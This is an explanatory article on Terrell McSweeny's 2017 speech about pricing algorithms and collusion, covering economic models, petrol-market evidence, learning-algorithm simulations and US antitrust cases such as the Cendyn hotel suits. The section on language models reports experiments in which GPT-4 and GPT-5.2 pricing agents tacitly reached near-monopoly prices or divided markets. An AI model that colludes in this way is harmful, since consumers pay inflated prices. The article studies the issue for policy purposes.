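# Terrell McSweeny's 2017 Oxford speech "Algorithms and Coordinated Effects"

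## What McSweeny said at Oxford

"Algorithms and Coordinated Effects" is a speech about software that sets prices. Terrell McSweeny, a Democratic member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave it at the University of Oxford on 22 May 2017. She argued that such software could strengthen cartels, let rival firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so, and help sellers charge some customers more than others. She wanted more research, more technical staff and, if the research confirmed the concern, tougher review of some mergers, but she did not want to ban the software.

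### The speaker and the occasion

The FTC protects consumers and promotes competition, and it shares the second job with the Department of Justice (DOJ). According to her FTC biography, McSweeny had been chief counsel for competition policy in the DOJ's Antitrust Division, and before that an adviser to Vice President Biden. The Senate confirmed her by 95 votes to 1, and she served from April 2014 (FTC, 2014) until April 2018.

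The FTC has five commissioners at full strength, but in May 2017 it had only McSweeny and Maureen Ohlhausen, the Republican acting chairman. Steptoe's *And Then There Were Two*, a law firm's note on what happens when the Commission runs short of members, dates this period from roughly February 2017 to April 2018. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2017) for 24 February and the FTC chart for 21 August, from before and after the speech, both show the same two names and three vacant seats. Because a split vote blocks any action, McSweeny could stop a case but needed Ohlhausen's vote to start one. This gives some weight to the usual disclaimer in McSweeny's first footnote that the views are her own and not necessarily those of the Commission "or any other Commissioner", since Ohlhausen was the only other commissioner.

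McSweeny spoke at a conference on online markets at Pembroke College. Ariel Ezrachi, an Oxford professor of competition law and one of the organisers, wrote in *Pembroke Host Conference on Digital Economy* that more than 170 delegates attended, including the heads of the British, French and German competition authorities. An FTC notice lists McSweeny on a panel called "Policy and Enforcement Choices". Ezrachi had also written the 2016 book *Virtual Competition* with Maurice Stucke. McSweeny weighed the book's warnings in her speech and took from it her account of how pricing software might lead to collusion.

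### Pricing algorithms and two kinds of collusion

An algorithm is a set of instructions for getting from some information to a result. Ohlhausen (2017), who spoke on the same subject the next day, gave the example of a standing order to buy 100 shares if the price falls to $50 or below. A pricing algorithm sets what a seller charges. A simple one might undercut the cheapest rival by a cent but never go below cost. A more elaborate one uses rivals' prices, stock levels, the time of day and data about the customer, and may revise its own rules based on past sales. The press often calls these programs "pricing bots", but McSweeny never used that term and spoke of algorithms and AI software.

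To see the difference between overt and tacit collusion, suppose two shops on the same street sell the same kettle. Each shop pays $20 per kettle, and together they sell 100 a day. If both charge $30, each sells 50 and makes a $500 profit. If one cuts its price to $29 and the other stays at $30, the cheaper shop sells all 100 and makes $900. The chance to earn more by undercutting a rival is much of what keeps prices down.

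The owners could meet and promise each other to stay at $30. This is overt collusion, or price fixing, and in the United States executives can go to prison for it. They could also stay at $30 without talking, because each can see the price in the other's window and expects the other to match any cut the same day. This is tacit collusion, which lawyers also call conscious parallelism and McSweeny mostly called "coordinated interaction". The customer pays $30 either way, but the law treats the two differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, forbids agreements, and tacit collusion involves none.

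### Collusion, with and without an agreement

McSweeny (2017), in *Algorithms and Coordinated Effects*, began by praising algorithms. She said that email, internet search and phone apps all run on them, and that an autopilot had just flown her across the Atlantic. She described the autopilot's advantage as "More data, faster reactions", which she called "an unqualified good" in most things. For pricing, however, she said the effects on consumers "are not as straightforward". This may be because, as in the kettle shop example, a shop has almost nothing to gain from cutting its price if a rival notices and matches the cut within seconds.

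Her first concern was overt collusion. In 2015 the DOJ had brought a case in which online poster sellers agreed on prices and used their pricing software to carry out the agreement. She acknowledged that price fixing is illegal whatever tool the conspirators use, but said that software "may make price fixing attempts more frequent and potentially more difficult to detect". A cartel has to catch members who cheat, adjust when the market changes and avoid detection. Software that makes the adjustments quickly and automatically leaves the members with less to discuss.

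She was more careful about tacit collusion, which she thought might come about in two ways. Competitors might all use pricing software from the same company, or their separate algorithms might "simply gravitate collectively towards higher prices on their own". She said such concerns were "still largely theoretical at this point", though recent examples suggested that they were "not fanciful". In support she cited only an economic model by Bruno Salcedo and a newspaper report about European petrol stations that had adopted AI pricing software and earned higher margins. She added that adopting such software is not in itself an antitrust violation, and that without more information nobody could tell whether the higher margins came from coordination or from charging different customers different prices, which a firm can do alone.

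### Price discrimination

Price discrimination means charging people different prices for the same thing according to what they are willing to pay. In one of the few flat predictions in the speech, McSweeny said that pricing algorithms "will undoubtedly lead to an increase in price discrimination". She left open whether the increase would be good or bad for consumers, since that was likely to depend on the particular market and algorithm.

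McSweeny illustrated the benefit of charging customers different prices with a cinema example, for which she cited a 2003 paper by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. Screening a film costs $20. Hannah would pay up to $14 to see it and Emily up to $8. If the cinema charges everyone $14, only Hannah comes and it takes in $14. If it charges everyone $8, both come and it takes in $16. Neither amount covers the cost, so the cinema won't show the film if it has to charge everyone the same price. It can cover the cost only by charging Hannah more than Emily, which could bring in up to $22.

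McSweeny jokingly offered $8 popcorn as the solution. A cheap ticket attracts Emily, and the cinema makes up the difference by selling snacks to customers like Hannah. It needs a method like this because it cannot tell by looking at the two women what each would pay. A pricing algorithm with enough data about each of them might be able to make a fair guess, and the cinema could then charge Hannah more without relying on popcorn.

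"Everybody wins," she concluded. That is true in a limited sense. The film is worth $22 to the two women together and costs the cinema $20, so there is a $2 benefit, and who gets it depends on the prices. If Hannah pays $13 and Emily $7, the cinema breaks even and each woman gains $1. If they pay $14 and $8, the cinema keeps the $2 and the women are no better off than if they had stayed at home.

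The example also depends heavily on the $20 cost of the screening. If the screening cost $10, a single price of $8 would bring in $16, the cinema would show the film at a profit, and Hannah would pay $8 for something she values at $14. Separate prices would still raise the takings to $22, but the same people would see the film and Hannah would pay $6 more. Price discrimination helps customers when it brings in people, or keeps products available, that a single price would shut out. When a single price already serves everyone, price discrimination can just move money from buyers to the seller.

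McSweeny did not work through that second case, but she made a related point about who pays more. The chief executive of a company that sells AI pricing software had told the *Wall Street Journal* that his product was about "making margin on people who don't care" and giving some back to people who do. She answered that price discrimination works just as well on customers who care very much but pay anyway because they "lack the practical ability to go elsewhere". For example, a shopper with no car and only one grocer within walking distance may look the same in the data as a shopper who doesn't care about price.

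The FTC has since addressed the same subject in *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). It accepts that a monopolist who knew exactly what each customer would pay could take the entire benefit of every sale, as the cinema does by charging $14 and $8. Real sellers guess imperfectly, and most have competitors. From what it calls limited research, the agency concludes that personalised prices probably raise profits, that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods get more sophisticated. The last finding is hard to reconcile with the cinema example, in which better information allows the film to be shown. The agency also concedes that the extent of the practice "is not well understood".

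US enforcement on individualised pricing now focuses mostly on disclosure. In the same document, published for comment in August 2026, the FTC says Congress has not given it the power to ban the practice outright. It also says that hiding personalised pricing from shoppers who reasonably expect everyone to pay the same price probably breaks Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. That rule falls under the agency's consumer-protection work, whereas McSweeny had raised individualised pricing as a competition problem. On 28 October the FTC (2026) followed up with an inquiry, ordering Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they use personal data to set prices and, where they employ gig workers, pay.

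The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, reports that the companies have 45 days to answer, until about mid-December. She also reports that the agency closed an earlier study, begun in 2024, because it had questioned consultancies and other middlemen and, by its own account, learned nothing from them about actual pricing decisions. Delta and JetBlue deny using personal data to set individual fares, according to Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*. Some states already have laws on personalized pricing. Skadden's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) lists a New York law that has required disclosure since November 2025 and a Maryland law, in force since 1 October 2026, that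 bars food retailers and delivery services from using shoppers' personal data to charge them more.

### Human limits, and what she proposed

McSweeny asked why algorithms should have mixed effects on pricing when they do so much good elsewhere. She answered that in pricing, "our human limitations may generate positive social externalities", meaning benefits to people outside the firms. Many markets have features that make them vulnerable to coordination, yet the firms in them compete hard. She attributed this to "a collective failure of market participants to solve the prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each does better still by breaking ranks. The kettle shops face this dilemma because both would prefer to sell kettles at $30, but each has a reason to undercut the other.

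McSweeny said that antitrust law exists to "encourage this failure", and that executives risk jail if they try to overcome it by making a deal. Algorithms might let firms escape the dilemma without overt collusion, which she said "would be great news for them but bad news for consumers".

This is the boldest idea in the speech and the least documented. The passage's only footnote cites the 2010 merger guidelines, in which the DOJ and the FTC then explained how they judged mergers, for the conditions that make a market conducive to coordination. It offers no evidence that human slowness keeps such markets competitive. McSweeny hedged the claim accordingly, with "may" and "in many cases". A program that can match a rival's price cut in seconds can also make its own cut just as fast, and McSweeny acknowledged that it would be an unambiguously good thing "in a great many cases" for firms to spot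 market changes sooner and respond more quickly.

McSweeny's first policy point was that "we shouldn't outlaw pricing algorithms." She ranked algorithms with the printing press for their contribution to the modern economy.

McSweeny said that if researchers found that pricing algorithms made it easier, in some circumstances, for rivals to coordinate, enforcers "may need to consider stepping up our aggressiveness" on coordinated effects. This term from merger review, which also appears in the speech's title, refers to the harm a merger does by making it easier for the remaining firms to collude, tacitly or overtly. Her proposal depended on a finding that nobody had yet made, and even then it committed enforcers only to considering a change. She did not announce a case or ask for a new law.

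McSweeny first called for research into whether algorithms were producing coordinated effects and, if so, under what conditions. She also wanted researchers to test whether the software, as it became "smarter and more autonomous", would tend towards a collusive outcome without anyone programming it to. She looked forward to the OECD's discussion of algorithms and collusion, due the following month.

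McSweeny spoke conditionally except when she discussed the agencies themselves. She said "with confidence" that pricing algorithms and AI software would require changes in enforcement practice. Enforcers, she said, would have to understand how the software works in particular markets. The FTC had already set up an office that included technologists and computer scientists, which she called "just a first step".

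## How pricing software could raise prices without an agreement

### The prisoner's dilemma and the speed of the reply

McSweeny's argument about tacit collusion starts from the prisoner's dilemma that the two kettle shops face. Some invented numbers show why the speed of a rival's reply matters so much. Two sellers earn 10 a day each if both charge a high price, and 6 each if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. Each seller therefore earns more by cutting, whatever its rival does. It earns 15 instead of 10 if the rival's price stays high, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival has already cut. So both cut and earn 6, when they could have earned 10.

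The sums change when the sellers meet every day and can answer each other. Suppose the market lasts 50 days, and a seller that notices a cut matches it for good. If the rival takes 30 days to react, a seller that cuts on the first day earns an extra 5 a day for 30 days, or 150. It then earns 4 a day less than before for 20 days, which costs it 80, so undercutting pays. If the rival reacts after one day, the gain is 5 and the later loss is 4 × 49, or 196. With these numbers a cut on the first day pays only if the rival needs more than about 22 days to react. (Near the end of the 50 days a cut pays however fast the rival is, but real sellers seldom know which day will be the last.)

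*Algorithmic Collusion* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2017), a note for the OECD discussion that McSweeny was looking forward to, compared human and software reaction times in the petrol trade. German station owners used to drive past their competitors several times a day and write down the prices. When one company raised its prices, the others generally followed three to six hours later. Software can follow within milliseconds, which makes it safer to raise a price first because the leader loses few customers while it waits for the others. The note quotes McSweeny telling the *Financial Times* in January 2017 that this was "a velocity of decision-making that isn't really human".

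Ezrachi and Stucke's evidence, though, was mostly about visible prices rather than algorithms. In Chile, petrol stations' margins rose by 10% on average after the government made them post their prices online. In Perth, Australia, six companies settled into a stable collusive pattern under a similar scheme, but it took 12 years. These cases support the view that sellers compete less when they can watch each other, but the claim that software would speed up this process was a prediction.

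Collusion also needs more than speed. *Algorithmic-facilitated Coordination* (Gal, 2017), written for the same OECD meeting, draws on three conditions from the economist George Stigler. Firms must reach an understanding on terms that suit them all, notice when someone departs from it, and be able to punish the offender. It must also be hard for new competitors to enter the market. Fast software plainly helps with noticing and punishing, but it is less obvious how two sellers each earning 6 would get to 10 without talking.

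### One vendor, or many separate programs

The two routes that McSweeny took from *Virtual Competition* partly answer that puzzle. In the first, competitors buy pricing software from the same company. Ezrachi and Stucke saw ordinary business reasons to do this, since the vendor already has the data and each seller saves the cost of collecting its own. But if most sellers in a market do this, their prices come from what the two professors called a similar "brain", whether or not the arrangement is legal.

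Jo, Creel and colleagues modelled a mild form of this in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025). Two firms each use a program to predict whether a customer would pay full price, and offer a discount if not. A customer wrongly denied a discount at one firm may still get one at the other, unless both programs make the same mistake. In the model, consumers are always worse off as the programs' errors become more alike, and firms sometimes choose a less accurate program because it matches their rival's.

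A vendor could do more than supply similar predictions. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, asked what an intermediary would tell competing firms about demand or costs to maximise their joint profit. The best policy is to report conditions exactly up to a threshold and, beyond it, to report only that the threshold has been passed. Prices then become rigid, and in some conditions they exceed the monopoly price.

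Simply sharing the information can have the opposite effect. In *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) studied firms with limited capacity that share data on how full they are. Sharing makes them compete harder, because each sets its prices in response to its rivals' actual occupancy rather than an average. Firms that are nearly full also have less to gain from colluding, because they have little room for each other's customers. The effect on prices therefore depends largely on whether the vendor passes on what it knows or withholds some of it to keep prices up.

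The American Antitrust Institute (2025), which favours strict enforcement, had already rejected models in which algorithms increase competition. It argued that price cuts made by real pricing software do not last, and that no pricing tool could be profitable if it lowered prices in all conditions. The second argument is weak because a single seller can profit from low prices by taking its rivals' customers.

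In the second route McSweeny describes, firms use separate algorithms that move towards higher prices on their own. This can happen without collusion of any kind. As *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains, a firm whose software reacts automatically will predictably undercut a slower rival. The slower firm knows it would gain little by cutting its price, so it doesn't, and both firms end up charging more than the competitive price. Neither gives up profit now in the hope of earning more later, as it would have to under collusion. McSweeny did not discuss this possibility.

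### Salcedo's model

The only economic model McSweeny cited to support her concern was by Bruno Salcedo, then at Pennsylvania State University, and dated from 2015. In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo 2016), two identical firms sell to customers who arrive at random. Each firm begins by choosing an algorithm, a rule that sets its price according to past prices. It must keep that rule until it gets a chance to revise it, which also comes at random. At that point, the firm knows its rival's rule and knows that the rival cannot change it for a while.

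A two-day example shows why this might push prices up. Each firm earns 2 a day if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 3, and the rival earns nothing. Firm 1's algorithm starts with the low price and then copies whatever firm 2 charged the day before. Firm 2 has read this rule. If firm 2 starts with the low price, it earns 1 on the first day and probably 1 again on the second. If it starts with the high price, it earns nothing on the first day, but firm 1's algorithm then copies the high price, and firm 2 can undercut it and earn 3. If µ is the chance that firm 1 revises its algorithm overnight, starting low earns firm 2 at most 2 + 2µ over the two days and starting high earns it at least 3 − 2µ, so starting high is better whenever µ is below one in four.

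In the full model, the firms look further ahead. One of them can adopt an algorithm that charges the high price for as long as its rival does, and responds to any cut by charging low prices from then on. A rival that has read this rule, and expects it to stay in place for a long time, does best by charging the high price too. Salcedo proved that if customers arrive often enough and revisions are rare enough, the firms' combined profits will almost certainly stay close to a monopolist's once each firm has had a chance to revise its algorithm. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own. He therefore claimed that algorithms not only make collusion easier but "inevitably lead to it".

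McSweeny added that in one version of the model the firms could hide their algorithms but chose not to. This choice makes sense because a rule that rewards a rival for high prices can only influence a rival that knows about it.

Emilio Calvano and three other economists wrote in a draft, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, that the result "hinges crucially" on each algorithm being able to observe and decode the others while they stay unchanged, and called the result's practical relevance controversial. Gal pointed out that a firm need not see its rival's code, since it might work out the pricing rule from enough of the rival's past prices, but she thought this would be much harder if a neural network set those prices.

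The requirement that revisions be rare is just as demanding. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, looked at the weight a firm gives to what happens after the next revision, which must be close to zero for Salcedo's proof to work. With interest at 5% a year, even a weight of 0.1 means that a firm revises its algorithm about once in 180 years. A firm that revises five times a year has a weight of about 0.99, at which near-monopoly pricing is no longer inevitable.

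Lamba and Zhuk assumed that each firm responds only to its rival's current algorithm, not to the whole history of the market. On that assumption, each firm eventually earns at least the competitive profit, and at least one earns roughly what it would if both charged the monopoly price. Their algorithms are easier to decode than Salcedo's because each is just a list of responses to the rival's possible prices, which the rival can learn by trying those prices one by one. A program that also reacts to stock levels and customer data would be harder to decode this way.

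### The Danish petrol stations

The *Wall Street Journal* report that McSweeny cited was about OK, a Danish petrol chain. OK hired the software company a2i Systems in 2011 because its stations had been in a price war for a decade. In a pilot study, stations running a2i's software averaged 5% higher margins. A margin of 10 cents a litre, for instance, would have risen to 10.5 cents.

Trade press coverage of the product gives some support to McSweeny's caveat that the extra margin might have come from price discrimination. According to CSP Daily News' *3 Examples of Artificial Intelligence in Fuel Pricing*, the program learns how customers and competitors behave at each site and raises prices when customers may be less sensitive to them. A station can raise prices this way regardless of what its rivals do.

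Ezrachi and Stucke drew on the same newspaper report, which described some petrol stations in Rotterdam that used a2i's software. At times the stations' prices moved in parallel, by more than two US cents a gallon within a few hours. They took this as support for their shared-vendor scenario. But the newspaper suggested that the software might have been detecting the same changes in demand at every station, in which case the parallel prices would not be evidence of coordination.

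The software has since spread beyond Denmark. PetrolPlaza's *Q&A with Frodi Hammer (A2i Systems)*, an interview with one of the company's founders, reports that 10,000 stations in more than ten countries use it.

### What happened to margins in real markets

McSweeny wanted to know whether algorithms were producing coordinated effects at all, and the best evidence again comes from petrol. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017 and a public database records the prices at every station. They could not see which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour typical of such software. Stations that choose to adopt it may differ from those that do not, so they relied on adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters. They estimated an average rise in margins of 9% in one draft of the study and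 12% in another, and found that margins rose only at stations with a competitor nearby.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on algorithmic collusion, reports the most telling result. In local markets with two firms, margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. This largely answers the caveat about price discrimination. If the software had only been better at estimating what customers would pay, it should also have raised margins at stations with no competitor and at stations whose only competitor had not adopted it.

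Even so, the study cannot show which of her two routes the stations took, because its data cover their prices but not their software. The four economists also said they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

Not all markets follow the German pattern. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites work by Brown and MacKay in which prices rise for all sellers when only some have faster technology. This fits the route to high prices without collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) lists findings similar to the German ones for online sellers of over-the-counter medicines and for e-commerce marketplaces.

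### Programs that learn by trial and error

McSweeny's question about software that colludes without being programmed to is easier to study in a simulation, where researchers know exactly what instructions the programs were given. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, became the model for later experiments. It used Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the best score, sometimes tries another, and updates the scores according to the profit. Several such programs sold competing products in a simulated market and could not communicate. They consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price, though usually somewhat below the monopoly price.

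The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. A price war followed, and the programs eventually returned together to higher prices, as Competition Policy International reported in *EU Study Finds That Algorithms Could Collude on Prices*. Calvano and colleagues thought this looked like the punishment that holds a cartel together.

Critics replied that programs with no strategy of punishment can produce the same dip and recovery. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes a direct test that switches off the learning and pairs each trained program with one from a different training run. A program that has learned a general strategy should be able to keep prices high with the new program, but one that has only settled into a pattern with the program it trained alongside may not.

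Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated a market with two sellers and found that a more modern learning method could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. That would take about five weeks if the programs changed their prices every minute, or 137 years if they did so once a day. In 36% of his simulations, the punishments the programs learned were severe enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. Where high prices lacked this support, a cut would typically have raised profits by only a few hundredths of a percent. Customers pay the high price in both cases, but a more alert competitor might find it easier to bring the price down when no punishment supports it.

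Pricing software does not always lead to high prices, and several studies address McSweeny's question about the conditions under which it does. Hansen, Misra and Pai, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated sellers whose programs experiment with prices while ignoring what competitors charge. Prices ended up above the competitive level when the experiments gave clear results, but settled at that level when random noise obscured the results.

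Whether prices rise also depends on the type of program. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes work by the computer scientist Jason Hartline and two students on programs with "no swap regret". In hindsight, such a program could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one price with another. When all sellers use programs of this type, prices always end up at competitive levels. This is no longer guaranteed if a seller uses a different type.

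The number of sellers may be the most important condition, and researchers have tested it least. Ezrachi and Stucke expected software to spread tacit collusion to markets with five or six large firms, and the OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) also said collusion might spread to markets where it had been hard to sustain. Most experiments since then have had only two sellers, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out. Both theory and laboratory work with people suggest that collusion gets harder as sellers are added.

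### Language models that set prices

Two drawbacks of Q-learning for a real business are that it needs long and costly training and that competitors can exploit it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether programs without these drawbacks would also collude. They put a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, in charge of each of two firms in a market copied from Calvano and colleagues. In each round, the model received both firms' recent prices and its own firm's sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that its competitor was a computer. The two models could not exchange messages.

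The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. One version repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profit. The other reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, but they were much higher under the first, where combined profits came close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about competitors.

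Fish and colleagues also looked for a reason in the models' notes. Out of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the market again. The model then set substantially higher prices. Notes about avoiding price wars can therefore raise prices, but they were so rare that they may explain only part of the result.

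GPT-4 was an early model, and a more capable one might have been more or less likely to collude. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2, and when the two firms use different kinds of pricing program. Language models can also collude by dividing a market instead of charging the same high price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models did this when choosing how much of each of several products to sell.

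## Whether existing antitrust law reaches such pricing

A high price does not by itself break US antitrust law. The DOJ and the FTC wrote that the antitrust laws are "not price-control statutes" in the US note to the OECD for its June 2017 discussion. The note is dated 26 May, four days after McSweeny spoke. Courts ask how the sellers arrived at the price. Two firms have probably done nothing illegal if their separate programs rose to near-monopoly prices, as the language models did in the experiments, but it is a crime for the firms to agree to set their programs that way.

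### The poster sellers

McSweeny's example of overt collusion was a cartel of independent retailers selling posters on Amazon Marketplace. The DOJ charged two executives and a retailer with price fixing, and by May 2017 the retailer and one executive had pleaded guilty. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, calls the case against one conspirator, David Topkins, the first criminal prosecution for algorithmic price fixing.

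In the US note, the two agencies explained how the scheme worked. Amazon typically lists the cheapest seller first, so each retailer had a strong reason to undercut the others. The conspirators used pricing software that anyone could buy. One set its program to find the lowest price among sellers outside the conspiracy and go just below it. Another set its program to match the first conspirator's price.

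Suppose a poster costs the sellers $6 and the cheapest outsider charges $12. Both conspirators charge $11.99. Without the deal, they might have kept undercutting each other, to $11.98, then $11.97, and so on down towards $6. The outsider's price still limited what the conspirators could charge, but they no longer undercut each other. Apart from occasional checks of a few prices, the scheme was largely automatic.

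A scheme like this leaves few of the meetings, calls and emails that investigators look for, which fits McSweeny's warning that software could make cartels harder to detect. She also warned that it could make them more frequent, perhaps because it saves work. Few people would negotiate the prices of hundreds of cheap posters every day, but a program can adjust them all with almost no work.

Ohlhausen (2017), the FTC's acting chairman, addressed the same worry the next day in *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, without mentioning McSweeny. She called some of the concerns about algorithms "a bit alarmist". Conspirators have always hidden what they do, she said, and the DOJ's leniency programme counters this by rewarding cartel members who confess early. Since 1997, she added, the department had imposed about $11 billion in fines for price fixing, and in recent years the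 average prison sentence for an executive had been 22 months. She also cited a 1990s case in which airlines had used a shared computer system to signal fares to each other, and the DOJ had recognised what they were doing.

Those figures count only the cartels that the department caught. Leniency also depends on someone confessing, and fewer people may need to know about a cartel that runs on software. Still, the two commissioners agreed that a price-fixing agreement is illegal whatever tool is used to carry it out. Ohlhausen also accepted that the agencies might have to investigate differently, as they had when businesses moved from paper to email.

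### Three petrol stations and a pair of binoculars

To explain why tacit collusion is legal, Ohlhausen described a desert town in 1970 with three petrol stations that charge the same price and no other fuel within 150 miles. Every Monday at six in the morning, one owner raises the price on his sign by five cents, and at ten he lowers it again. He never discusses this with the others, but eventually they match his increase and the higher price stays. Nobody has broken the law, because each owner decided alone after looking at a public sign.

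Drivers still pay more, and Ohlhausen did not deny it. She would leave the owners alone because "there is no sensible remedy here". Ordering the kettle shops from the earlier example to stop talking to each other would change nothing, because they never talked. A judge would have to order each shopkeeper to ignore the price in the window across the street, or else decide what a kettle should cost. Ohlhausen cited a 1992 appeal ruling in which the court called it nearly impossible to devise a workable order of this kind.

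Courts have heard real cases similar to McSweeny's story. Sethi describes one from Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, where customers accused four of the nine petrol stations of fixing prices. Petrol there cost on average 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. The appeal court found no evidence of an express agreement and explained that the stations could easily watch and respond to each other's prices.

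Ohlhausen then supposed that the owners had binoculars and could read each other's signs from their offices. Binoculars make tacit collusion easier, she said, but the law does not ban them, and she saw a single firm's pricing algorithm in the same way. But a program can do more than help an owner see a price cut, because it can also match the cut before many customers have noticed. Ohlhausen said that tacit collusion usually collapses if the products differ, sales are infrequent or prices are hard to see. McSweeny worried that software might keep prices high in markets where people would have failed to do so.

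In the US note, the agencies accepted part of that worry, writing that rapid automated pricing probably reduces what a firm gains from offering a discount. But they assumed that people write the rules a program follows, and set aside software that makes its own decisions as "too speculative to consider at this time". McSweeny had just asked for research on such software. Experiments since then have made the subject much less speculative, but they do not affect the agencies' legal point that a firm that sets its own prices does not violate Section 1 unless it has an agreement with another firm.

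When McSweeny spoke in May 2017, antitrust lawyers were unsure how much attention tacit collusion by algorithm deserved. Competition Policy International (2017) asked in that month's issue whether authorities should spend "precious resources" on it or were "searching for an oasis in the desert".

### When competitors share a vendor

McSweeny treated competitors' use of the same pricing software as a possible route to tacit collusion. Ohlhausen considered a worse case, in which the vendor collects each firm's confidential pricing strategy and uses it to raise prices across the industry. She suggested replacing "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect everyone's secret pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

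Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The vendor is the hub, its customers are the spokes, and a court also needs to find a "rim", meaning an agreement among the customers. The customers can agree without speaking to each other. In a 1939 Supreme Court case that Sethi recounts, a cinema chain wrote to several film distributors demanding that they make rival cinemas charge more. The letter named all the recipients, so each distributor knew the others had received the same demand. Each would have lost by complying alone but stood to gain if they all did. The court held that going along with the plan, knowing the others had been asked to do the same, was enough for a conspiracy.

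The agencies applied the same idea to software in the US note. Competitors may have made an illegal agreement if they sign up with one vendor on the common understanding that the others will use the identical algorithm, but probably not if they unknowingly buy the same program, even if their prices end up aligned. On this view, McSweeny and Ohlhausen could both be right, because whether there is an illegal agreement depends on what the customers knew and accepted.

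Two lawsuits have since tested the distinction. Both concern Cendyn, a company whose software recommends room rates to casino-hotels. In Las Vegas, guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations. On appeal, they dropped that claim and argued instead that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Bea (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument because the contracts obliged the hotels to pay for software and left them free to compete on price.

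Judge Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If such a firm tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a later check-out, but each still has every reason to compete. Unlike a research firm, however, a pricing vendor recommends prices to both sides of a price war. Sethi points out that the vendor has a reason to discourage price wars, since clients who lose money undercutting each other may stop paying for its advice.

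The decision left two questions open. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and Bea noted that the analysis "might change" if it had shared such data. He also did not decide how the law would treat a firm that handed over its pricing decisions completely. The American Antitrust Institute urged the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case in October 2025. The guests later asked the Supreme Court to hear it, and the Court declined on 20 April 2026, Law360 reported.

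Guests in Atlantic City did make the missing allegation. They said that the hotels continuously fed private data on prices and occupancy into Cendyn's Rainmaker software, which used all the hotels' data to recommend each one's rates. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations, and Cendyn scored them on how often they overrode one. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. On 29 July 2026 another federal appeal court, the Third Circuit, ruled in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* that this was enough for the case to go ahead.

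The Third Circuit put particular weight on the economics of casinos. Rooms bring in gamblers, so a casino-hotel with empty rooms has more reason than an ordinary hotel to cut its rates. The Atlantic City hotels allegedly kept theirs high, which the judges thought made sense only if each hotel expected the others to do the same. "We can think of no other explanation," they wrote. In the Las Vegas case, where guests described a similar shift from filling rooms to charging more for them, Bea had already suggested that a firm making this change may simply be pursuing profit. The gambling income makes that explanation less convincing for casinos, but the Atlantic City guests will still have to rule it out with evidence, because the court has so far only assumed that their allegations are true.

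Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, write in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the two rulings may conflict sharply enough to interest the Supreme Court. They expect the Atlantic City hotels to ask for a review. But they also list differences between the cases that seem large enough for both decisions to stand. The Las Vegas guests had dropped the claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. The DOJ supported the guests in both cases, and Goerlich and colleagues note that its view of shared algorithms has been the same under Presidents Biden and Trump.

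The Third Circuit ended its discussion with Ohlhausen's question about Bob, which it used as a legal test. Her speech was meant to calm fears about algorithms, but it helped to revive a lawsuit over one. Writers have cited McSweeny's speech to describe the problem rather than for a legal test. Brattle's *Price Bots* (2021) quotes her list of three concerns, and Sethi cites her for the idea that collusion is changing its form.

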